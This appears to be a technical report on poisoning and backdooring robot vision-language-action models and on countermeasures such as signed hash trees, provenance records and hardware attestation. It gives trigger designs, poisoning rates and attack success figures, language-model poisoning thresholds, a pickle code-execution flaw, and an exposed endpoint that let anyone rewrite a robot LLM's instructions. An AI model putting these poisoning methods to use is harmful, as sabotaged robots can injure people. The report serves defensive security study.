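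These figures have the same weakness as the comparison between 50% and 6.7%. The main results omit the failure rate of an unpoisoned model from the altered starting position, so the unfamiliar position alone may have caused some of the failures. The attacker also has to set that position before the robot starts. Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do this during calibration. A technician could sabotage the arm in simpler ways, although a backdoor would be harder to trace.

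### Triggering one wrong action

A backdoor can cause harm without taking over the whole task, for example by opening the gripper at the wrong moment and dropping a glass or a pan of hot water. Xu and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

The researchers poisoned episodes by drawing a red dot in the corner of the camera images and changing the recorded gripper command from closed to open. Other versions added the word "carefully" to the instruction, with or without the dot. During testing, the trigger appeared once the arm had lifted the object. The attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. The researchers trained three models for each setting and averaged the results.

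| Poisoning rate | Approximate number of poisoned episodes | Success with the dot | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 5 | 99.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.31% | 1 | 98.7% | 31.2% |

The poisoning rate is the share of training episodes that are poisoned. The paper gives only these percentages, but 0.31% of the 432 training episodes is about 1.3, so one poisoned episode, or possibly two, was enough to make the arm drop the object almost every time the dot appeared. Without a trigger, the poisoned models kept about 99% of the clean model's success rate.

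The results for the word varied widely around their averages. At 0.31%, the reported variation implies that the word worked in about nine out of ten trials with one of the three models and almost never with the other two. A manipulator who relied on a word and a single episode could not know in advance which result a developer's training run would produce.

The result for the dot comes from very favourable conditions. The software always drew the dot at exactly the same place in the image, in both training and testing. When the researchers moved it to the centre, success fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. Anyone who can draw on a robot's camera images while it works has probably already broken into the robot and would have little need for a backdoor.

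A physical object is a more realistic trigger, but its position in the image changes as the arm and camera move. Xu and colleagues tested one on a real Franka arm, using a small blue cube as the trigger and poisoning 4% of the episodes. The attack worked in 20% of 200 trials. That is a low success rate, but a robot that drops one object in five whenever a certain cube is nearby would still be a hazard.

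The backdoor carried over to new tasks. The researchers poisoned a model on one group of LIBERO tasks and tested it on another group for which it had no training episodes. In 96% of the trials in which the arm lifted an object, the dot made the arm drop it. Opening the gripper is the same movement in every task, so a few poisoned examples can affect many tasks.

### Substituting another task

It is harder to make a robot complete a task that the attacker has chosen. The arm has to approach the right object, grasp it, carry it and release it in the right place, correcting its movements along the way. A mistake at any stage makes the task fail.

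Zhou and colleagues had people steer a simulated arm to record demonstrations for GoBA. In each poisoned episode, the operator moved a box with a toxic-material label to the right side of the table. The written instruction still described the original task, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Nobody needed to alter the recordings afterwards, so a signature made at the time of recording would not reveal the poisoning.

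With 10% of the episodes poisoned, the VLA π0 moved the box to the intended place in 97% of trials on average, and OpenVLA in 58%. In most of its other trials, OpenVLA reached for the box but could not complete the movement. Both models almost always failed the original task when the box was present, but performed about as well as models trained without poisoned data when it was absent.

The researchers also tested lower rates. LIBERO has ten tasks in each group and 50 clean demonstrations of each task, so a 2% rate is one poisoned episode per task.

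| Poisoning rate | Poisoned episodes | Robot completed the substituted task | Original task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 5 per task | 84.9% | 100% |
| 2% | 1 per task | 66.5% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 1 in half of the tasks | 22.9% | 56.9% |

The drop between 2% and 1% is steep because only half of the tasks had a poisoned episode at 1%, and this backdoor, unlike the gripper command, did not spread to other tasks. In the tasks with a poisoned episode, the robot completed the substituted task about 46% of the time. A contributor who wants to redirect a general-purpose robot may therefore need poisoned episodes for each task that the robot might be performing.

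A physical trigger also has practical complications. In another of the GoBA tests, the trigger was a packet of cookies. The robot completed the substituted task in 62% of trials with one packet in the scene, but in only 27% with three. Sometimes it picked up the right packet and then stood still until time ran out, possibly because another packet was still lying near where it had picked up the first. An everyday object can also activate a backdoor when the attacker is nowhere near, for example if the robot's owner buys the same brand of cookies.

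Li and colleagues used an object combined with a word in the instruction as the trigger, and poisoned 4% of the episodes. Across three VLAs and four groups of simulated tasks, the robot carried out the substituted task in 58.4% of trials on average, but in only 28% on the group with the longest and most varied tasks. The word alone worked better than the object alone, at 67% against 46%, so the red dot experiments don't show that words are weak triggers in general.

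In Li and colleagues' tests on a real Franka arm, the backdoored models completed the substituted task in 50% of trials with the trigger, almost as often as they completed their normal task without it (60%). Xu and colleagues achieved a 20% success rate with a similar arm and trigger object, but their attack required one action within a very short time, while Li and colleagues judged the whole task.

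Failure rates are harder to interpret than rates of completed substitutions. Li and colleagues warn that counting every failed task as a successful attack includes failures that would have happened anyway. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published a comparison that avoids this problem by reporting both failures and completed substitutions, along with the failure rate of unpoisoned models in the same scenes. They tested the data-only methods on four VLAs with 1% poisoning and ran 500 triggered trials for each combination of model and task group.

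| Average across task groups, by model | Substituted task completed | Original task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned models | 0% | 6% to 32% |
| GoBA | 8% to 17% | 73% to 94% |
| BackdoorVLA | 11% to 18% | 70% to 94% |

A method that also controlled training reached averages of 75% to 80% for completing the substituted task.

At this poisoning rate, then, a contributor can usually disrupt a task but can seldom choose what the robot does instead. Detailed results for two of the models show that the robot nearly always approached the trigger object, and that the low completion rates came from failures at later stages. With one of these models, many GoBA trials failed after the robot lifted the object but before it let go, and many BackdoorVLA trials failed because the released object did not come to rest in the right place. A robot that grabs a knife and drops it partway through the attacker's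 task may still hurt someone.

Control of training seems to matter much less when the attacker only wants to disrupt the task. In the same comparison, *BadVLA* made the original task fail in 67% to 91% of trials, slightly less often than GoBA with each model. These results call for some caution because Huang and colleagues re-ran these methods as competitors to their own method. Zhou and colleagues reported a completion rate of 22.9% for GoBA in their original 1% test, which is above the averages here, although the set-ups differed.

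### Whether the number or the share matters

If honest episodes without the trigger do not weaken a backdoor, a manipulator should need the same number of poisoned episodes however large the training set is. If they gradually weaken it, the manipulator needs a certain share of the training set. The difference hardly matters for a training set of 320 episodes, but 1% of a pool of a million would be 10,000 episodes.

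The best evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

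The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

*SilentCall* (2026) supports this with a test on an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples decided the outcome here too, but the number needed was several times higher than 250. There is evidently no universal threshold, and the number found for one model and one behaviour is a poor guide to the number for another.

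The robot experiments do not separate the effect of the number of poisoned episodes from the effect of their share of the dataset. In each experiment, the researchers kept the size of the original dataset roughly the same and varied only the amount of poisoned data, so the number and the share rose together. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned episodes at three while increasing the clean ones from 320 to several thousand.

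Bühler and Schutera assume that the share of poisoned episodes matters, and project that an attacker would need about 230 episodes to make up 1% of the 22,900 community episodes in SmolVLA's pretraining data. They call it an open question whether the attack would work at that scale. If only the number of poisoned episodes matters, three might be enough, or 0.013% of the pool. Three is probably too few, though, because the pool covers many tasks, and three episodes of moving a Lego brick may not affect the others.

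Even 230 episodes would not be hard to supply. At 15 seconds each, they amount to about an hour of recording, and editing existing episodes requires no robot. The datasets in SmolVLA's pretraining data averaged about 48 episodes, so five datasets of ordinary size would be enough. One person could upload five without standing out, since the most prolific contributor to the later community collection supplied 57. The developer would still have to select those datasets for training.

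A direct comparison of the robot and language-model numbers does not show that robots are easier to poison, because one episode can supply many training examples. Episodes in SmolVLA's pretraining data average about 460 frames, and each frame can serve as a separate example. Three such episodes would supply nearly 1,400 examples, although in the SmolVLA experiment the images within each poisoned episode were copies of a single frame.

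The robot experiments also put the poisoned data into the last stage of training. This closely matches the case of an owner who downloads a small dataset to teach a robot one task. Someone who poisons a pretraining pool faces a further obstacle, because the robot's owner will often train the model again on clean demonstrations. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor in a language model, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *BadVLA* reports backdoors that survived further training, but in that study the attacker controlled the original training.

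## Signatures, version records and provenance

Someone other than the person who recorded a shared dataset may manipulate it, since files can change at several points on their way to a robot. Hashes and signatures expose changes made after the contributor signed the data. Provenance, a record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it, helps a developer find the step where a change happened.

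### A protected upload, step by step

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters for a file of any size.

1. The contributor's software hashes every file in the dataset.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash is left. This arrangement is a hash tree, and the last hash is its root.
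3. The contributor signs the root. A program combines the root with the contributor's secret key to produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.
4. The software sends the root, the signature and the public key to a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones unnoticed.
5. The downloader's software hashes the files it received, rebuilds the tree and compares the result with the signed root. It also checks the signature, whether the key belongs to the expected contributor, and whether the log contains the entry.

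An example with four episodes shows how the tree works. It replaces SHA-256 with a rule simple enough to calculate by hand, which multiplies the left fingerprint by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. The episodes have the fingerprints 12, 47, 83 and 25. For the first pair, 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, so their combined fingerprint is 65. For the second pair, 3 × 83 + 7 × 25 = 424, which gives 24. Combining these two results gives 3 × 65 + 7 × 24 = 363, so the root is 63, and the contributor signs it.

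Someone then edits episode 3 so that the gripper opens too early. The episode's fingerprint changes to 58.

| Part of the tree | Signed version | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Episode 2 | 47 | 47 |
| Episode 3 | 83 | 58 |
| Episode 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes 1 and 2 combined | 65 | 65 |
| Episodes 3 and 4 combined | 24 | 49 |
| Root | 63 | 38 |

The downloader calculates a root of 38, but the signature covers 63, so the software rejects the dataset. If the contributor also published the rest of the tree, the downloader can trace the change to episode 3. The left half still gives 65, but the right half no longer gives 24, and episode 3 is the only episode in that half that has changed. The attacker could publish 38 as the new root, but could not sign it without the contributor's secret key.

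Two digits would be far too short in practice. An attacker who tried a few hundred slightly different edits would probably find one that still had the fingerprint 83. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which rules out that kind of search.

A tree also lets someone check one episode without downloading the others. In a tree of four episodes, someone checking episode 3 needs the fingerprint of episode 4, the combined fingerprint of episodes 1 and 2, and the signed root. In a tree of 50,622 episodes, the size of Hugging Face's third community collection, checking one episode takes only 16 such fingerprints.

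A hash tree works less well with LeRobot's current format, which packs many episodes into one file. Hashing whole files would reveal that a file had changed but not which episode. The tree also has to include the small files that hold task descriptions, episode boundaries and scaling values.

### Keys and public logs

A signature is only useful if the downloader knows whose key made it, and keeping a secret key safe for years is a burden for a hobbyist with one robot arm. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids the need for a long-lived key by having contributors log in with an account they already have, such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the account to a new key and expires after ten minutes. The signing software signs the files, discards the key and records the signature in Sigstore's public log, which shows that the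 signing took place within those ten minutes. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner.

A signature made with a stolen key is mathematically valid, so a downloader has no reason to reject it. But if downloaders accept only signatures that appear in the log, the thief has to leave a public entry, which the real contributor can find. The log also makes it harder for a repository to give one customer a different version of a dataset without anyone noticing. However, somebody has to read the log to catch either problem, and a robot may already have used the data by then.

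The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes with Sigstore or the developer's own key. The same method would work for files other than model weights, so a contributor could use it to sign a folder of episodes. Robot owners who download only a policy's weights could also use the signature to check whether anyone had replaced the weights since the developer signed them.

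### What a provenance record adds

A signed root identifies a set of files but gives no account of how they came about. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a vocabulary for that history. It has three basic categories:

- **Entities** are things, such as a video file or a dataset.
- **Activities** are events that use or produce entities, such as a recording session.
- **Agents** are the people, organisations, programs or robots responsible.

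Standard relations link episodes, datasets and maps to their origins. A recording session generates an episode, a merged dataset derives from an earlier one, and a map is attributed to the person who drew it. Because these relations have fixed names, a program can follow them back from a trained policy to the recordings used to train it.

Suppose a contributor, Ana, records a small robot arm putting a cup on a shelf. In the provenance record, the episode is an entity, the session is an activity, and Ana, the arm and the recording software are agents. Ana signs the root of her dataset, and at this stage anyone can check everything.

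Ben then improves the labels. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) describes a LeRobot command for this. It uses a vision-language model to add timed descriptions of the stages in each episode, and it can save the result as a new dataset. Ben's dataset has a different root, so Ana's signature does not cover it. A useful record would give Ana's root, the exact version of the labelling model, its settings and the new root. Even then, running the model again might produce different wording, so repeating Ben's work might not confirm his labels.

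Next, Clara merges Ben's dataset with 400 others. She drops some episodes, renumbers the rest and packs them into shared files. *VLA-$\Delta$* (2026) similarly combined demonstrations from three existing sources, converted them to one format, then filtered them by whether the images, instructions, robot states and actions were complete. Filters like these can run without any information about who recorded an episode.

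Finally, Dev converts the videos to a different compression format. LeRobot has a command that re-encodes a whole dataset at once. The pictures look the same to a person, but every video file has a new hash. A downloader who compares these files with Ana's originals cannot tell from the hashes whether Dev only re-encoded them or also changed what they show.

The provenance chain probably breaks most often when datasets are merged. The merged dataset has to preserve hundreds of separate histories, and it normally appears under one person's account. Contributors' names may be kept, since the maintainers of the large community collections can still count their contributors. But a name does not identify a version of the data, and without the version a developer may be unable to reconstruct the training data exactly, as with RoboJev.

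Ben, Clara and Dev could keep the chain intact by each signing a statement containing the root they started from, the program they ran and the root they ended with. A developer could then trace the cup episode back to Ana. An auditor with access to the earlier files could also rerun steps that always give the same output, such as renumbering, and compare the roots. If Clara's statement is missing, the developer can confirm what Clara published but has to trust her about everything before it.

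### How far robotics has come

Ortega, Wiest and colleagues wrote in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (May 2026) that they knew of no earlier studies on provenance modelling for robotics data. Their claim concerns formal models, but robots have kept simpler histories for longer, such as RoboEarth's time stamps and "updated by PR2" notes.

The team worked with simulated tests in which a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, drove to a goal indoors. They extended their testing software to record PROV relations automatically. These relations connect a floor plan to the map and 3D model generated from it, to the test conditions, and to the logs and videos from each run. A researcher can search the records to find, for example, which inputs led to a particular result.

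Collecting this information was difficult even in simulation, where software controls almost everything. Some programs offered no way to change how they wrote their files, so a wrapper program had to record the details. Some default settings did not appear in any file. Ortega and colleagues add that on a real robot, some information may be available only at startup.

They also compared existing ways of documenting datasets. Croissant, a metadata standard for machine-learning datasets, and Datasheets for Datasets, a documentation template, make data easier to understand and reuse, but do not by themselves provide formal provenance or long-term archiving. Open X-Embodiment does not provide either, and people find it mainly through papers, project pages and word of mouth.

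This work was meant to let other researchers repeat the tests. A PROV record that allows this may still be little use against fraud, because a dishonest contributor can write false statements in it. Signing the record shows who made the statements and prevents later changes to them, but does not make them true.

In October 2026, Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, presented a prototype that addresses later changes. It keeps a log of what a robot believes about its surroundings, such as "the cup is on the counter", and links each belief to the observations behind it. Every entry includes the hash of the previous one:

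hᵢ = SHA-256(vᵢ, i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the update, i is its position in the log, vᵢ is the version of the record format, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. Changing an old update changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry.

Li tested the log on 103 simulated recordings of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The software detected all 412 changes Li introduced, and the log took up 1.72% more storage than a plain one. A correctly written hash chain should catch such changes, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed.

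Writing speed was a bigger problem. The software rechecked the whole log before each addition, so writing 100 entries one at a time took about two seconds, but writing 500 took 52 seconds. Checking a log of 500 entries took 0.14 seconds. Li acknowledges that this version is too slow for fast streams of data and suggests adding entries in batches or saving verified checkpoints.

An attacker who controls the whole log can also defeat the hash chain. After changing entry 40 of 100, the attacker can recalculate the hashes from entry 40 onwards so that the log is consistent again. Detecting the change requires something the attacker doesn't control, such as a signature on the final hash or a copy of that hash on another computer.

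LeRobot 0.6.0 lets robots upload episodes while they work, and a chain like Li's could suit these uploads. If each upload contained the hash of the one before, a downloader could detect a missing or replaced episode. LeRobot 0.6.0 also automatically marks every frame in which a person takes over from a policy to correct it, so a developer can tell which actions came from the person and which from the policy.

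### What the Hugging Face Hub records about a contributor

Datasets on the Hub use Git, a version-control system made for source code. Each upload creates a commit, a saved version with its own hash. Git calculates this hash from the files and the previous commit, so the hash works much like the root of a hash tree and already gives the Hub a good way to identify exact versions of a dataset.

It provides weaker evidence of who made a change. The Hub's page for one file in a copy of openpi, software for running the π0 policy, shows an account name, the message "Upload folder using huggingface_hub", the short hash 1be5b40 and the word "verified". Contributors can sign commits with their own keys, but this upload went through Hugging Face's standard library, where the contributor logs in with an access token and the Hub creates the commit. For such an upload, "verified" probably confirms only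 that someone used the account's credentials, in which case a thief with a stolen token would get the same label.

The main metadata file in LeRobot's dataset format has fields for robot type, frame rate and number of episodes, but none for a signature or the identity of the operator or the individual robot. A contributor could add a signature file, but LeRobot's ordinary loading process would not require anyone to check it.

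The Hub does scan for malicious pickle files. Pickle is a common Python format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain commands that run when someone opens it. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), the Hub had 2.7 million models in April 2026 and used several scanners to warn users about suspicious pickle files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* also advises people to load models from users they trust and to rely on signed commits. The scanners look for harmful code, which a poisoned episode doesn't need because its images and joint positions are ordinary data.

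### Content swapped after listing

A dataset can change after it passes inspection. Suppose a maintainer examines a contributor's cup dataset on 1 March and adds its name to a list of approved data. On 20 March, the contributor replaces three episodes. A developer who follows the list on 1 April downloads the new episodes under the approved name, although the maintainer never examined them.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) called this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, because the maintainer and the developer see different content. They studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, which anyone could buy and use to serve new images. The researchers calculated that for $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

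The remedy is to pin the content, which means listing a hash along with the name. In the example, the maintainer would list the hash of the commit from 1 March. A developer who requests that commit gets the inspected files, even though they were replaced on 20 March. If the contributor deletes the repository, the download fails, which is inconvenient but safe. The maintainer can avoid that problem by keeping a copy.

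Only pinning the full commit hash fixes a dataset's content, because the dataset's owner may be able to move a version name to another commit. By default, LeRobot's loader requests a tag such as "v3.0", which identifies the file format version. LeRobot's standard tools move this tag to the new commit when a contributor uploads changed data. Two developers who request "v3.0" a month apart can therefore train on different episodes.

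Pinned hashes cause some extra work. Carlini and colleagues noted that websites often resize or recompress images, so an exact hash rejects many harmless changes. It would also reject a robot dataset if the owner re-encoded its videos or corrected a spelling mistake in an instruction. The maintainer would have to inspect the new version and update the list, and developers would miss improvements until then.

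### Official guidance and EU law

In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI published *AI Data Security* with cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to track the provenance of their data, check hashes when they store or move it, and sign the original version. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. They recommend signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. For datasets that refer to content on the web, they advise publishing a hash for each item and checking it on download, which defends against swapped content. The guidance is not binding, and a hobbyist who uploads 15 episodes is unlikely to read it.

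Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components. The Act does not prescribe hashes or signatures. The duty falls on the company that provides the high-risk system, so a person does not take it on by uploading recordings of a toy arm, but a company that trains an industrial robot on those recordings might.

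Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk requirements were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers of machinery, including robots, to protect software and data that are critical to compliance with safety requirements against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in that software. A signed record of which policy a robot was running, and when someone replaced it, would help to meet that requirement, but the record would not necessarily cover the episodes used to train the policy.

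### A flaw that bypassed the data checks

Checking stored files does not protect the messages a robot exchanges while it works. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes how LeRobot can use a policy server on a powerful computer to calculate actions and a client on the robot to carry them out. The robot can then perform one set of actions while the server calculates the next, and in Hugging Face's tests it finished tasks about twice as fast.

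In April 2026, a critical flaw in this connection became public as CVE-2026-25874. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the channel had no login or encryption, and both ends unpacked incoming messages with pickle. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could therefore make it run a command by sending one in a message. The server checked that each message was of the right type, but according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874*, it did so only after unpacking the message, when the command had already run. A malicious server could also use the flaw to take over the computer that controlled the robot.

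Valid signatures on training data don't protect a robot once an attacker controls the server that runs its policy. A developer could pin each dataset, check every signature, train a policy and load it onto the server. An attacker on the same network who gains control of the server with one message could then replace the policy, turn off the hash checks or send the robot different actions.

The repair took months. According to The Hacker News, a researcher using the name "chenpinji" reported the problem in December 2025. LeRobot's developers acknowledged it in January and said this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck found the flaw independently and published details in April, when there was still no fix. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said the project had mainly been a research and prototyping tool, so deployment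 security had not been a strong focus.

VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* gave version 0.6.0 as the planned release for the fix. SecureLayer7 describes a code change that replaces pickle in the connection with JSON, a plain text format, and safetensors, Hugging Face's format for numerical data. Neither format can carry commands that run when the data is opened.

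The announcement of version 0.6.0, released on 7 July 2026, does not mention the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version after an update on 16 July. The fix is therefore probably in 0.6.0, although OSV took its version range from the original vulnerability record and did not test the new release. Anyone running the policy server on version 0.5.1 or earlier should assume they are vulnerable.

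Removing pickle stops an attacker on the network from running commands in this way, but SecureLayer7's account of the fix does not mention a login or encryption. If the fix added neither, the attacker could still send the server false camera images, or intercept the connection and pass false actions to the robot.

Like LeRobot, the conversation software for Reachy Mini Lite, a small robot that talks to people using a language model, can have an open channel. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) reports that when the robot's owner started this software with the web interface switched on, any device that could reach it over the network could change its settings without logging in. Two requests were enough to replace the model's standing instructions. The change took effect immediately, could survive a restart, and happened without any warning to the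 operator.

### Valid signatures on harmful data

A contributor can sign a poisoned dataset as easily as a clean one. If the operators in the GoBA experiments had signed their staged demonstrations, every hash would match and every signature would be valid. The provenance record could also be accurate, including the operator's name and the date. A developer who pinned the commit of BadLIBERO, the dataset from those experiments, would get the same poisoned episodes each time.

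A signature shows whose key approved the files, but not whether the contributor was honest or whether malicious software changed the files before they were signed. Hardware-backed evidence, in which the robot or camera signs its own recordings, can reduce the risk of such tampering, but a recording of a staged demonstration would also carry a valid signature.

Signatures are more useful after someone discovers the poisoning. A developer can look up everything else signed with the same key, find the policies trained on that data and retrain them without it. The manipulator also loses their reputation, which matters much more to a university laboratory with hundreds of datasets than to someone who opened an account last week and can open another.

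## Attesting the robot, its sensors and the recording

If a robot signs each episode while recording it, the signature exposes any later edit, including one made before the contributor signs the files. But a stranger who downloads the episode has little reason to trust a robot's signature without knowing what hardware and software produced it. Attestation is signed evidence of that hardware and software, and remote attestation lets another computer check the evidence over a network.

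### How remote attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the usual vocabulary. Their document, also known as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, although this one is informational and not a formal standard. It has three main roles:

- **The attester** is the device that produces evidence about itself, in this case the robot.
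- **The verifier** compares the evidence with the values it expects and signs the result.
- **The relying party** uses the result to make a decision. Here it is the repository, which has to decide whether to list an upload as attested.

The verifier depends on the manufacturer to vouch for the chip that holds the robot's signing key, and on the software's publisher to supply the hashes of approved versions.

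The evidence comes from measured boot. When the robot starts, a small program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader and then runs it. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before loading and running it, and the operating system can do the same for the recording software. Each program's hash is therefore recorded before the program can hide a change.

These hashes need a place where later software cannot rewrite them. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip with registers that running software can add to but not overwrite:

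new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next program)

If someone alters the recording software, the final value differs from the one the verifier expects. The TPM signs this value with a key that never leaves the chip. The TPM does not inspect programs itself, so the result is only as reliable as the first program in the sequence, which is why that program is in read-only memory.

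A contributor could still try to reuse old evidence, for example by saving it from an unmodified robot in March, changing the software in April, and sending the March evidence with the April recordings. To prevent this, the verifier sends the robot a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the robot includes it in the evidence it signs. The verifier can then reject the March evidence because it lacks the nonce sent in April.

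In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) added a TPM to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi 4 computer. The robot had to answer a challenge with its identity and boot hashes before it could join the fleet's network. This check added 314 milliseconds to start-up. All four attacks in their experiments targeted the network, so the results do not show whether the check would catch altered software. A check at start-up also misses anything that changes while the robot is running.

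### Signing an episode as a whole

Measured boot identifies the software on the robot but says nothing about a particular recording. The robot also has to sign the camera frames, joint states, actions, times and instruction, and it has to sign them together. One possible scheme is a hash chain that starts from the verifier's nonce N and the instruction L:

h₀ = hash(N, L)

hₜ = hash(hₜ₋₁, t, timeₜ, framesₜ, statesₜ, actionₜ)

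The software computes a new hash at every time step. After the last step, the robot signs the final hash, the number of steps and its boot evidence. A 15-second episode at 30 steps per second has 450 steps but needs only one signature. Downloaders receive compressed video, so the software has to hash the frames after compressing them.

Signing each stream separately would let an attacker mix streams from different episodes. Suppose a contributor records 50 episodes of equal length, and the robot signs the frames, states, actions, times and instruction of each one separately. The attacker could take each of these five parts from any episode, which gives 50⁵, or 312.5 million, combinations with valid signatures. Only 50 of them happened. One of the others might pair a video of a cup going onto a shelf with the actions that dropped a cup into a bin.

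Signing each frame separately has a similar weakness, because an attacker could assemble a frozen video from copies of one frame, each with a valid signature. In the chain, each hash depends on the step number and everything before it, so repeating, removing or swapping a frame changes the final hash.

The nonce shows that the robot signed the episode after the challenge, but as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a device may sign values it collected long before. The recording software therefore has to take its data directly from the sensors and reject stored files, and the verifier uses the software's hash to confirm that the robot runs a version that does this. Recorded times are less certain, because many trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read or change) have no clock of their own.

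A robot usually consists of several devices. RFC 9334 describes a large network router whose main unit collects evidence from the other units and passes it to the verifier. A robot's main computer could do the same for its cameras and arm controller. If a camera cannot produce evidence, the computer can attest only that it received certain images, not that they came from that camera.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

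Cameras that sign their files already exist outside robotics. Some follow C2PA, a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity for attaching a signed record of origin and edits, called a manifest, to a picture, video or sound file. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Re-encoding a file removes the manifest, and so do most ways of uploading it. Signed robot videos could lose their manifests this way, because people who merge datasets may re-encode the videos.

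C2PA also guarantees less than some of its publicity suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the only security claims in C2PA's specifications are that checking software can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the file outside certain excluded parts. An ordinary manifest also would not cover joint states and actions, although a robot maker could add a hash of them as a custom entry.

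Where the signing happens in the device also matters. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, explains that the link between an image sensor and the device's processor usually has no authentication. If someone feeds computer-generated video into that link, the signing software will sign it as a real recording. In Jang's design, the sensor and processor first authenticate each other. The sensor then adds a check value to every frame, and the processor signs the result inside a trusted execution environment.

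Jang's prototype, which combined a Sony sensor, a programmable chip and a Raspberry Pi, was too slow for video at 30 frames per second. Computing the check value for one frame of 1920 × 1232 pixels took about 10 million clock cycles, so that rate would need about 300 million cycles per second, more than the design could manage on that chip. Jang concludes that the task needs dedicated circuits, which some phone processors already have. In October 2024, the MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind a widely used camera link, published specifications for protecting camera data in cars. Robots could use cameras built to the same specifications.

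### Secured communication in ROS 2

A robot's camera driver, arm controller and recorder are often separate programs that exchange messages through ROS 2, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*, call the de facto standard for robot software. By default, ROS 2 does not encrypt messages or check who sent them. An optional security extension adds certificates, access permissions and encryption, which prevent an outsider on the network from altering joint states on their way to the recorder. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, found on a real Franka arm that secured ROS 2 still delivered false sensor data as authentic, because it protects messages in transit but does not check whether their contents are true.

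The extension also slows communication. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports ROS 2 benchmarks in which messages took 1.55 times as long on average with the extension as without it. *Design and Benchmarking of the Data Distribution Service* (2026) tested DDS, the default message system beneath ROS 2, for use in farm machinery. Encryption reduced throughput by about 74% with one receiver and 62% with two, and signing alone reduced it by a similar amount. An arm recorded 30 times per second could probably tolerate the longer delay, but the lower throughput might be a problem for a robot with several cameras.

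Most hobbyists would not benefit from this protection. Cadene and colleagues describe how LeRobot controls the motors of low-cost arms through its own software, so the arms' joint readings do not pass through ROS 2.

### Robot logs and protected processors

The hash-chained log that Li tested is too slow for a 450-step episode lasting 15 seconds because it rechecks every earlier entry before adding a new one. Hashing itself is much faster. *AuditWeave* (2026), a log for office software and AI tools, recorded about 44,600 hash-chained events per second on one processor core. Hashing the video would take additional computation.

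*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, periodically signs the log's latest hash or stores it with a separate service to expose an attacker who deletes or replaces the whole log. The attacker could still remove anything recorded since the last signed or stored hash without being noticed, so a robot that signed or stored the hash after each episode would risk losing only one episode this way.

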